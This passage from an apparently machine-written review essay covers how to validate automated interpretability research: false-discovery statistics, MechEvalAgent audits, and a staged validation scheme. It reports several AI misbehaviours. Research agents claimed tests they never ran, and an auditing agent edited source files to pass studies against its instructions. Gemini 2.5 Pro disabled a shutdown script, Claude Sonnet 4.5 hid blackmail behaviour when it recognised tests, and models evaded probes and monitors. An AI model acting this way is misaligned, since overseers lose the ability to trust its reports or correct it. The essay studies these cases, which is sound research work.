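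Another case study shows why readers may need the code as well as the paper. A student model trained only on safe laboratory advice from an unsafe teacher model gave unsafe answers to 49% of test questions, compared with 18% for a student of an ordinary teacher. The teacher was a version of Qwen3.5-9B according to the main text, but Qwen2.5-7B according to the appendix. The discrepancy matters because teacher and student start from the same model in the usual version of this experiment.

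### Agents that audit interpretability studies

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, a system that checks a study by running its code. It tests whether the conclusions match the results, whether someone can reproduce the results, and whether the findings extend to a new model or new data. To test reproducibility, one agent repeats the experiments without seeing the final report, so it can't copy the conclusions, and another compares the two sets of results.

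They tried it on 30 studies. Agents had produced 20 of them, half replicating known findings and half exploring open questions, and the other ten were published human work. More than 90% had at least one problem with reproducibility, and 80% had at least one mismatch between claims, plans and evidence. Some problems were as minor as a missing software package, but others undermined the conclusion:

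- An agent replicating the IOI circuit reported that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis. Its circuit's logit difference was −4.2% of the whole model's, so on average the circuit slightly favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion.
- An agent studying unanswerable questions claimed to have found an important circuit, but ablating it had only 0.73 times as much effect as a random ablation.
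- An agent studying acronyms tested its circuit on just the first 20 examples without mentioning it. On the full dataset the score was 0.72 instead of 0.66, so the shortcut had not even helped.

Human reviewers used the same checklist and took 2.2 hours per study on average. MechEvalAgent took under 30 minutes for most of the agents' studies and about an hour for those done by humans. It caught 67 of the 87 problems that the reviewers found and flagged 51 more. Its verdicts agreed with the reviewers' more than 80% of the time, but agreement fell to about 45% when it could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it.

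The 51 extra problems are probably not all real. MechEvalAgent ran three times on each study, and an item passed only if it passed all three runs. If each run wrongly failed a sound item 5% of the time, and the errors were independent, the item would fail overall 14% of the time. Some disagreements were also about style, such as whether repeated blocks of code count as redundant. The reviewers rated the agent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they were three of the paper's authors, and each study had only one reviewer.

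One subtle problem among the 20 that only people found was in a study of how models handle several languages. The study presented a neuron's score of +0.13 as an average over all tasks, but the figure came from the translation task alone.

The auditing agent also needed supervision. In early runs, it sometimes edited a study's source files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to the files and used version control to detect any changes.

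## How searching raises the rate of false findings

An agent that can run an experiment in minutes can test thousands of hypotheses. At that scale, a test that works well for one carefully chosen hypothesis can produce mostly false findings.

### When most candidates are false

Suppose a search tests 10,000 hypotheses, 50 of which are true. The test accepts 80% of true hypotheses (its power) and 1% of false ones (its false-positive rate). It will accept about 40 true hypotheses and 100 false ones (1% of 9,950), so only 29% of the accepted hypotheses are true.

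Suppose a test accepts 80% of true hypotheses and 1% of false ones. If a researcher uses it on ten well-motivated hypotheses, half of them true, it will accept 4 true ones and 0.05 false ones on average, so about 99% of the accepted hypotheses will be true. If an automated search uses it on 100,000 candidates, 50 of them true, it will accept about 40 true ones and 1,000 false ones, so only about 4% will be true. Generating more hypotheses makes each accepted one less trustworthy unless enough of the new ones are true.

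A second test with the same error rates, run on the 140 accepted hypotheses, would keep 32 true ones and one false one, so 97% of those kept would be true. But this assumes the two tests make independent errors. If half of the 100 false hypotheses passed the first test because of a flaw that both tests share, those 50 will pass again, and only 39% of the final list will be true. Two probes trained on the same prompts could easily share such a flaw, while a probe and an intervention on new prompts are less likely to.

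### Why the winning score is too high

Many searches keep only the highest-scoring hypothesis. If a search tests 10,000 worthless hypotheses whose scores are normally distributed noise, the best score will be about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. A single hypothesis would score that high by chance only about once in 20,000 tries.

Luck also inflates the scores of good hypotheses. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and each measurement adds random error with the same standard deviation. The highest-scoring of 10,000 hypotheses will then score 5.4 on average, but its true quality will average only 2.7. The search has found a good hypothesis, but half of its score is luck, and only a measurement on new data will show how good it is. The "climbing randomness" in the search for Gemini probes was this kind of effect.

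More data largely fixes this problem. With 100 times as many prompts, the random error is a tenth as large, and the winning score is only about 1% too high.

### Flaws that more data does not fix

More data doesn't help when a scorer consistently overrates certain hypotheses, because repeating the measurement repeats the error. Suppose a scorer measures true quality exactly, except that a flaw gives one hypothesis in 10,000 an extra 10 points. A search over 100 hypotheses will rarely include one of these, and its winner scores about 2.6 on average, with a true quality of 2.5. A search over 100,000 will almost certainly include several, and one of them will win. The average winning score rises to 11.5, but true quality falls to about 1.5.

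*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a more general condition, which depends on how common extreme errors are compared with extreme quality. If extreme quality is more common, searching harder keeps helping. As extreme errors become more common, further search becomes useless and then harmful. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a well-known experiment from 2023 in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised against a learned reward model. The reward kept rising, while quality peaked and then fell. (They measured quality with another reward model standing in for human judgement.)

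Interpretability scorers have flaws that a search could exploit. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. Texts that did not activate the feature had 3.6 marked tokens on average, and texts that did had 1.9. A rule based only on the number of marked tokens, with no access to the explanation, was 97% accurate, compared with 84% for the language models that did the scoring. The rule required the number of marks in the non-activating texts in advance, but a version that inferred this number from unlabelled texts was still 90% accurate.

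Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks, and does not conclude that published rankings are wrong. But a scorer trained on such data could learn shortcuts. In 91% of the stored excerpts that activate a feature, the activation peaks on the middle token. A small scorer that Chen trained on the excerpts without explanations scored 83% as high as the same model trained with them. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score a rule can get without the explanation, and checking that shuffled explanations score poorly. On excerpts cut at random positions, one scorer's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.33 when given the right explanation and 0.01 when given a shuffled one.

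Other scorers have different weaknesses:

- **Faithfulness** can favour the worse of two circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of the same size from the same search method, and found cases where the more faithful one did worse on held-out prompts. The search had already found a better circuit, but the score was a reason to reject it.
- **Detection** does not penalise an explanation that also fits other features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reports a collision rate of 82.1%, where a collision means that one description fits several features. Human experts wrote those descriptions, so the figure does not measure the effect of optimisation, but a search for high detection scores would have no reason to avoid collisions.

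An agent can also exploit a test it can consult. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, studied an agent that designs small machine-learning systems and explains its choices, for example by naming the input features that matter. A verifier removes a named feature and checks whether accuracy drops. On a credit-scoring task, 50% of tested claims passed when the agent could try removals before committing to its claims, and 40% passed when it could not. Yet on held-out data, access to these trials lowered the score for how much the stated reasons mattered from 0.034 to 0.016. A scoring rule that applied only to the smaller systems the agent chose when it had this access may partly explain the drop.

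Lee and colleagues also increased the verifier's weight in the search to see whether the agent would raise its average by making fewer claims. It did not, but it never received feedback on the number of claims, so it had little chance to learn this strategy.

### Correcting for the number of tests

Researchers usually correct for chance findings by demanding stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Méloux and colleagues describe a 2009 study done without this correction. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and tested many spots in its brain. Some of the spots seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

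The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 10,000 tests, a threshold of 5% becomes 0.0005%, which limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%. False-discovery control is less strict and limits the expected share of accepted hypotheses that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which does this, ranks the p-values from lowest to highest. With a target of 10%, it finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.1 × k/10,000, then accepts the first k hypotheses.

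The table applies these rules to the earlier example of 50 true hypotheses among 10,000, assuming one-sided tests with normally distributed scores.

| Rule | True hypotheses accepted | False hypotheses accepted | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 1% | 40 | 100 | 29% |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 5 | 0.05 | 99% |
| False-discovery control, 10% | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| Threshold of 1%, then a second independent test | 32 | 1 | 97% |

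The independent test does best because it uses new data, which the search needs for only 140 hypotheses. With 2.8 times as much data for every hypothesis, the Bonferroni rule would again find 40 of the 50.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied false-discovery control to 512 SAE features in Pythia-70M. For each feature, the method generates a "knockoff", a random copy that has similar correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the label, here the sentiment of a film review. If many knockoffs look more useful than the originals, chance explains much of the apparent signal. The method selected 129 features at a target false-discovery rate of 10%.

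Enkhbayar takes this to mean that at most 10% of the 129 are false, but the guarantee is about the average over many repetitions. The guarantee also depends on approximating the features as normally distributed, which is questionable for SAE features because they are zero on most inputs. The test measures association with the label, so a selected feature may still have no effect on what the model does.

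An agent that tests hypotheses one at a time has to judge each result before it has all the p-values to rank. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, used a method that gives the search a limited allowance for error. Each test uses up some of the allowance and each discovery restores some, so the threshold becomes stricter during a run of tests without discoveries. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, 41% of discoveries were false with a fixed threshold of 5%, compared with about 1% with this method.

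None of these corrections can fix a biased p-value, so Sargsyan also built a sandbox in which the agent's code cannot open the test data, even if it has the exact file path. The sandbox does not protect public datasets, which the code may be able to get elsewhere.

### Why adaptive search breaks simple corrections

The standard corrections assume that the hypotheses do not depend on the test data. An adaptive search uses earlier results to choose what to test next, so its later hypotheses can fit the quirks of that data.

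Suppose a search has 1,000 prompts with random labels and 1,000 features that are each on or off at random. Each feature predicts the labels with about 50% accuracy. The search reverses the features that scored below 50% and combines all 1,000 in a majority vote. Each feature now agrees with the labels slightly more often than not, and these small advantages add up to a vote that is about 79% accurate on these prompts but only 50% accurate on new ones. The vote would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 1,001 tests (the 1,000 features and the vote), because 79% is 18 standard deviations above chance.

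According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014), the amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of questions when the analyst fixes them in advance, so going from a thousand questions to a million only doubles it. When the analyst chooses new questions after seeing exact answers to earlier ones, the amount can grow in proportion to the number of questions, so the same increase could require a thousand times as much data.

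Collecting new data for every test avoids the problem. This is often easier in interpretability than in other sciences, since a program can generate thousands of new indirect object identification (IOI) prompts. But testing on new prompts from the same template does not show whether a finding holds for other templates.

Another solution is to limit the information the search gets from each test. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman et al., 2015) introduced an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. If a hypothesis does about as well on the held-out data as on the training data, the analyst learns only that. Otherwise, Thresholdout returns a score with random noise added. The analyst can then safely reuse the held-out data many times, unless too many of the hypotheses overfit.

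### Measured error rates

The clearest measurements of agents that choose their own tests come from economics. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated 100 trials of a job-support programme that had no effect on anything. They gave coding agents the data and asked them for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result (p ≤ 0.05) 54% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%.

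The tests themselves were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran GPT-6-Luna's analyses on new data that contained no effects, only 4.1 to 5.9% were significant. The false findings came from choosing the analysis after seeing the data. The prompt encouraged exploration, and results varied with the task. On real data about minimum wages, for example, Sonnet showed no sign of favouring significant results.

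These percentages are not false-discovery rates for ordinary research, where some effects are real. A count of significant results is therefore hard to interpret unless the true effects are known. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) reports that its agent found two to four times as many significant hypotheses as other methods, but an agent could also produce that increase by searching more freely.

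The closest figures in interpretability for the rate of false findings come from Khan and colleagues, whose agents assigned the wrong role to 21 to 33% of components. Those components were already known to matter, so a search over thousands of arbitrary ones could have a much higher error rate.

### Logs, replays and tests fixed in advance

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that typical systems keep no record of the comparisons they discard. Logs can expose some bad practices. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that agents sometimes suggested removing days with unfavourable results, and that its team now audits sessions for this.

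Even a complete log is not enough for a valid correction, because the number of tests depends on the data. On random subsamples of the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol reported running between 6 and 194 tests. A valid correction would also have to cover the tests the model would have run on different data.

Gunsilius and colleagues address this by running the agent again on many subsamples. GPT-6-Luna's original analysis of the minimum-wage data had a p-value of 0.025. The agent chose the same analysis in 12.6% of subsamples where its p-value was at least that low, and in 7.2% of the others. The corrected p-value is

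(0.025 × 0.126) / (0.025 × 0.126 + 0.975 × 0.072) = 0.043.

In the simulated trials, this method reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positives from 98% to 5%. It took 640 extra runs per dataset, and it works only if the agent chooses the same analysis reasonably often. It also misses more real effects. With 240 extra runs, it detected an effect 50% of the time, while a test fixed in advance would have detected the same effect 79% of the time.

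Fixing the hypothesis and the test in advance is simpler, but it rules out exploration on the same data, so researchers can explore on one set and then run a fixed test on another. Chen did this with the mark-counting rule for unlabelled texts. The rule was 90.5% accurate on the features used to find it and 90.2% accurate on 500 new features in a test fixed in advance. The result is clearly not due to chance, yet the rule doesn't use the explanation at all. A fixed test on new data can confirm that a high score is repeatable even when the score doesn't measure what it is supposed to.

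## In what order to validate before automating

A researcher has to test the scorer as well as the hypotheses it selects. Testing the scorer before the search runs at scale takes less work, because a flaw found later casts doubt on every hypothesis the search has kept.

No experiment has compared different orders for these tests. The seven stages below combine tests that separate groups have proposed or used. Less demanding tests mostly come before more demanding ones, and the order limits the possible causes of each failure.

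### Seven stages and their stopping rules

| Stage | Question | Evidence that passes | Result that stops the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planted mechanisms | Does the scorer favour true explanations when the answer is known? | It ranks true explanations above false ones in most planted models | It does no better than chance on models planted in more than one way |
| 2. Null models | Does the score fall when there is nothing learned to find? | The trained model clearly outscores the null models | Null models score about as well |
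| 3. Direct interventions | Do cheap scores agree with real patches in the model under study? | The largest real effects have high scores | Several of the largest real effects have low scores |
| 4. Exhaustive comparison | Does the search find the best candidates when someone can test them all? | It finds them with far fewer tests than random picks need | Random picks do as well with the same number of tests |
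| 5. New inputs and interventions | Do the hypotheses predict results that the search never used? | Predictions written in advance hold, and those of rival hypotheses fail | A simpler rival predicts the results equally well |
| 6. Black-box baseline | Does the finding help someone who can already question the model? | They do better with it at the same cost | It makes no difference (though it may still be true) |
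| 7. Wider automation | Does the share of false findings stay low as the search grows? | Audits of random samples stay under a limit set in advance | The share exceeds the limit, or the auditors miss deliberate errors |

After a failure, the researcher can change the scorer or the search and repeat the stage, but only with new planted models or new prompts, so that the test doesn't become part of the search.

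### One probe through all seven stages

In this example, with invented numbers, a chat model answers multiple-choice questions, some of which come with a hint, such as "My professor thinks it's B". A researcher has trained a linear probe at layer 20 to predict whether the hint decides the answer, meaning that the model would answer differently without it. The researcher gets the true labels by running each question again without its hint. If the method works, the researcher wants a language model to propose thousands of similar probes for other influences on the chat model's answers.

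The scorer multiplies the probe's selectivity by a gradient estimate of its causal effect. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy minus its accuracy on arbitrary labels, which is 0.40. The causal effect is how far patching the probe's direction from the run without the hint would move the model back to its own answer, as a share of the difference between the two runs. The estimate is 0.60, so the score is 0.24.

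**Planted mechanisms.** That score means little until the scorer has succeeded on a case where the answer is known. The researcher fine-tunes 20 small models on prompts containing conflicting hints from a professor and a friend, training half to follow the professor and half to follow the friend. Both hints are in the prompt, so probes can read both, but each model uses only one. The scorer ranks the hint the model uses higher in 18 of the 20 models, while probe accuracy alone does so in 11, about what guessing would achieve. Published circuits would be a poorer test, since Haklay and colleagues found that a language model could recite parts of one from memory.

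This stage comes first because a bad result here has fewer possible explanations than in an ordinary model, where a low score could mean that the scorer failed or that the hypothesis is false.

**Null models.** The researcher makes 39 copies of the chat model, keeping the token embeddings but randomizing the weights in the later layers, and retrains the probe on each copy with the original labels. Selectivity is the only measure that makes sense here, because a hint barely changes a random network's output. The highest selectivity among the null models is 0.18, perhaps because the chat model relies on hints when questions are hard, and hard questions contain rarer words. The real probe's selectivity of 0.40 is higher than all 39, so p = 1/40 = 0.025.

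If a search had picked this probe from hundreds, the fair comparison would be with the best probe the same search finds in each null model, which also corrects for the number of probes tried. The null comparison needs no patching, so it can show how much of the score comes from the text alone before anyone uses compute on interventions.

**Direct interventions.** Next, the researcher trains probes for three properties at 32 layers and four token positions, 384 in all. To check whether the gradient estimates are good enough, the researcher runs real patches on the 50 probes with the highest scores and on 50 others chosen at random. The random sample helps catch probes that the estimate wrongly put near the bottom. The layer-20 probe has a real effect of 0.41 instead of the estimated 0.60, which lowers its score to 0.16. Such an error is acceptable if the ranking stays largely the same, but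 otherwise the researcher needs a better estimate before searching.

**Exhaustive comparison.** Because there are only 384 probes, the researcher can patch the rest too and learn the true ranking, in which the layer-20 probe comes third. The automated search finds one of the top three within 90 tests. One success is weak evidence, since 90 random picks would include one of the top three 55% of the time, but the search also succeeds in 19 of 20 repeats with different random seeds, which luck cannot plausibly explain. If the space were too large to test completely and the search found nothing, the researcher could not tell whether the search was bad or there was nothing to find.

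**New inputs and interventions.** The probe might only detect that a hint is present, or that the question is hard. In the Oxford research agenda *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez recommends inputs for which rival hypotheses make different predictions. For example, to learn whether a neuron in a medical model detects age or risk, a researcher can test it on young patients with many risk factors and elderly patients with few. For the hint probe, such inputs are prompts with a hint that the model ignores and hard questions without a hint.

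Suppose the probe fires on 84% of new answers that a hint decided, 9% of answers where the model ignored the hint, and 6% of hard questions without a hint. Both rival explanations then fail. But when the hint is an answer left in a file name, the probe fires only 35% of the time, so the researcher has to narrow the claim to hints stated in words. Patching the direction on new prompts restores the model's own answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for random directions.

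The last prediction is about behaviour, which is the kind of evidence Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team asks for in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team considers "this SAE feature is causally meaningful and seems to represent test awareness" weaker support than "steering with this vector makes the model blackmail people more often". A researcher who knows where the probe works also knows which cases to include in the next comparison.

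**Black-box baseline.** An auditor who knows which sentence is the hint can delete it and run the question again, so they don't need the probe. A fair test therefore uses transcripts in which nobody has marked the influence, and gives auditors with and without the probe the same time and compute. If auditors identify 61% of the influenced answers without the probe and 74% with it, with equal numbers of false alarms, the probe improves detection by 13 percentage points.

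Simple methods are often hard to beat. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they never needed to examine its internals. Given the results from Karvonen and colleagues, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls it an open challenge to make tools for examining internals clearly useful to interpretability agents.

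In other cases, outside access was not enough. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) describes an auditing game in which the team that could only use the ordinary interface failed to discover the model's hidden goal. In a later comparison of eight techniques, searching the training data and examining SAE features worked best. However, the model had been trained to conceal its goal, and the artificial documents used in training made the cause easier to find than it might be in an ordinary model.

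**Wider automation.** The language model now proposes probes for other influences, such as flattery or the user's stated nationality. The researcher sets a limit of 10% false findings, and auditors repeat all the checks on 60 random findings from the first batch. If all 60 hold up, the researcher can be 95% confident that the true share of false findings is below 5%. If two fail, that upper bound rises to about 10%, which is the researcher's limit, and the search should pause. The sample has to be random because the error rate among the highest-scoring or most interesting findings can be higher or lower than among the rest. Checking a sample of rejected hypotheses would also show what the search is missing.

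### How much evidence each use needs

Suppose a suggestion has probability p of being true, takes effort c to follow up, and brings benefit b if true, with b and c in the same units. It is worth pursuing when p > c/b. For example, a one-hour check that would save 20 hours if the suggestion is true is worthwhile when p is above 5%. By that standard, the earlier list of accepted hypotheses would be worth following up, even though only 29% of them were true.

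A decision that does harm if the finding is wrong needs more. If acting gains g when the finding is true and loses l when it is false, then acting is worthwhile when

p > l / (g + l).

If acting on a wrong result loses 99 times as much as acting on a correct one gains, the probability p that the result is correct has to exceed 99% before acting is worthwhile. An auditor who delays a release for a week because of a false alarm loses much less than one who approves a dangerous model because a probe wrongly indicated it was safe, so the same probe can be reliable enough to justify a delay but not a release.

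Google DeepMind describes a case of this asymmetry. Anthropic's standard alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become good at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for test awareness, derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This was a good reason to distrust the original 0%, even though nobody fully understood the direction and subtracting it may have had side effects. If the rate had stayed at 0%, that would have been much weaker evidence of safety. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not bring out the blackmail that this one revealed.

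Using a probe in a training reward is different because training can change what the probe measures. Suppose a developer penalises the chat model whenever the layer-20 probe fires. The model can reduce the penalty by ignoring hints, or by encoding its reliance on them in a form the probe doesn't detect. The probe's output looks the same in both cases, and evidence from before training can't rule out the second. The developer has to keep a separate measurement, such as rerunning questions without their hints, out of the reward and check it throughout training.

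One step in the Oxford agenda has this problem. Barez imagines a doctor who wants a medical model to ignore hair colour. A second model, the "investigator", reads the first model's activations and answers questions about them. The system adjusts the medical model's weights until the investigator answers "No" when asked whether hair colour influences the decision, then verifies the correction by asking again. Because the weights were adjusted to produce that answer, it is no longer evidence that the correction worked. The agenda also calls for testing the medical model's behaviour on varied patients and checking that the bias has not returned through a related feature. These tests are much more informative than repeating the question.

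A monitor that adds to other safeguards needs less evidence than one that replaces them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### The case for checking afterwards

Many researchers would rather generate explanations first and test them later. An explanation takes little effort to produce, and a good enough test can confirm it even if an unreliable method suggested it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worked this way in their audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where unreliable explanations led them to the faulty training examples behind the language-switching bug. Waiting for a trustworthy score for the explanations could have delayed that discovery.

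Lindsey's team explores even more freely, according to Google DeepMind. The team starts with an interesting question and tries features, probes and steering until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but unhelpful during the research. One project started from the question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is and had no definite goal for a month or two. The team then noticed that the main axis of variation in some activations seemed to track the character. They decided only then to test whether holding the model at the "Assistant" end of the axis made it harder to manipulate.

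Google DeepMind's own approach is more structured. Researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, and try the simplest methods on it first. In exploratory work, they aim to learn within about two weeks whether an idea is promising, then look for a task that can validate it. If they can't find one, they drop the idea or allow themselves one extension.

Researchers are also under pressure to move quickly. Lindsey explains that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to understand networks fully over the long term to work that could improve safety now or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models may be revealing less of their thinking in writing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes tools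 that read activations more urgent but also harder to validate, because researchers check them partly against written reasoning.

These are good arguments for exploring with unvalidated tools, but the successful examples involve a few explanations that skilled people chose and then checked carefully. Google DeepMind attributes part of the success of Lindsey's team to good judgement and early access to new models, and doubts that the team's freer approach would suit most researchers. If an automated search produced 1,000 findings, checking them at the 2.2 hours per project that human reviewers needed in the study by Bai and colleagues would take more than a year of full-time work. Google DeepMind also lets researchers choose the validating task after exploring. This freedom matters little when a person tries two or three tasks, but an agent that can try thousands will probably find one that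 its hypothesis passes by luck.

Google DeepMind's experience with SAEs suggests that scores should be tested early. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged progress largely by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. Nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a lower error made possible. The team predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. It now thinks it would have found the limits of SAEs much sooner by testing them on practical tasks.

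This experience also counts against leaving the black-box comparison until the sixth stage. A researcher should probably start with a day or two on a rough version, and drop the project if prompting already solves the problem. The full comparison still belongs later, because if a tool fails it before anyone has tested the scorer, the failure could have several causes.

Google DeepMind is also sceptical of research on tiny models and on models with artificially trained behaviours, because they may have odd properties that don't generalise. This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions about current models from planted mechanisms, but it is weaker when the mechanisms are used only to rule out bad scorers. The team itself recommends planting a hidden goal in a model and asking people who don't know the goal to find it.

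*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a reply that broadly supports Google DeepMind's approach, warns that a proxy task becomes a worse guide the harder people optimise for it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only recognises explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

### Automating the evaluation too

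If agents produce findings faster than people can check them, checking afterwards only works if agents do much of it. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the project that became MechEvalAgent, Tan (2025) argues that the bottleneck has shifted from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting the results. Tan calls interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents because the experiments need only a model and some compute, and many claims can be tested causally. But agents don't always run the tests they report. Some claimed ablations that were missing from their code, and one "validated" a circuit component by checking that it was on the agent's own list of components, without running the model.

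Code access catches errors like these, but Tan admits that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the evaluating agent. Human judgement is an imperfect standard because reviewers disagree about what counts as generalising. It could mean that the method works on other tasks, that the same mechanism appears in other models, or only that the general idea applies elsewhere.

Planted errors offer a partial answer. Barez proposes deliberately introducing side effects into a model and measuring how often the verification step catches them and how often it rejects sound work. Researchers could likewise add findings that contain deliberate mistakes to the queue that the evaluating agent reads. If the agent catches 80% of them, and 100 of the next 1,000 real findings are false, about 20 false findings will get through, or more if real mistakes are subtler than planted ones. False alarms need measuring too,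 because when Bai and colleagues stopped their evaluating agent from running code, it tended to reject too much work.

Barez wants to judge explanations mainly by what people can do with them. The proposed study would give doctors and other experts predictions that contain planted errors, and compare how many errors they catch with the system's explanations, with a model's own written reasoning, and with no help. It would also count how often an explanation leads an expert to reject a correct prediction. This is a strong test of usefulness, and it penalises explanations that are merely persuasive.

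The agenda goes too far in treating intervention results as ground truth, on the assumption that a fix based on a proposed location works only if the location is correct. In Mechanist's study of beliefs, the intervention helped most in the model where the search for the mechanism had failed, so the explanation behind a successful fix needs its own test.

### Interpretability research as an optimisation target

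With reliable automatic tests, an AI system could search for better interpretability methods as well as better explanations. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* proposes a reward for this:

1. A research agent develops a method and applies it once to the target model, without knowing which tasks will follow. The result is a stored analysis, such as a set of SAE features.
2. A second agent attempts a range of new tasks with and without the analysis.
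3. The reward rises with the improvement in performance and with the compute saved on the tasks.

The reward subtracts the second agent's unaided performance, which serves as the black-box baseline. The tasks should be hard to solve from behaviour alone, easy to check, and easier in principle for someone who can look inside the model. One example is predicting how much each worked example in a prompt contributes to the model's performance. Researchers can compute the answer once by brute force, then use it to score any number of methods. The proposal rules out language models as judges, because the search would learn to exploit their biases.

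The proposal estimates that about 25 tasks would be enough to divide into training, validation and test sets, which seems low for a long search. Suppose there are ten validation tasks, and a worthless method's measured gain on each varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Its average gain then has a standard deviation of 3.2 points, and the best of 1,000 worthless methods will appear to gain about 10 points. A separate test set would expose this, but only the first few times anyone used it.

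The baseline also has to be strong. If the reward were measured against a weak predictor, changes that only help the predictor use information it already has would increase the reward and look like progress in interpretability. Most of Claude Code's successful changes on Pando were of this kind.

Even a perfect reward of this kind would select for usefulness rather than understanding. The proposal's author gives a 40% chance that optimisation would lead to a full account of the network or to general structures that explain much of its performance. The author gives another 40% chance that it would produce either a collection of task-specific tools with no systematic insight or methods that win by optimising inputs and outputs without interpretability.

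The proposal limits its tasks to the model's inputs and outputs. Adding predictions about interventions could favour methods that describe the mechanism. For instance, the research agent could predict how the output will change after a patch it has never seen. Checking the answer by running the patch takes little compute. Google DeepMind accepts such predictions as proxy tasks, for example that removing a "refusal direction" will make a model comply with harmful requests. Some of the models should also contain planted mechanisms, so that researchers can check whether a rising reward still means that the agent is finding the right mechanism.

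The hardest safety problems may not fit such a reward. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* notes that searching for inputs that make a model behave badly usually requires a judge to recognise bad behaviour, and enough optimisation will exploit the judge. It also doubts that a method developed on short tasks would reveal a model's plans to pursue a goal over a much longer period.
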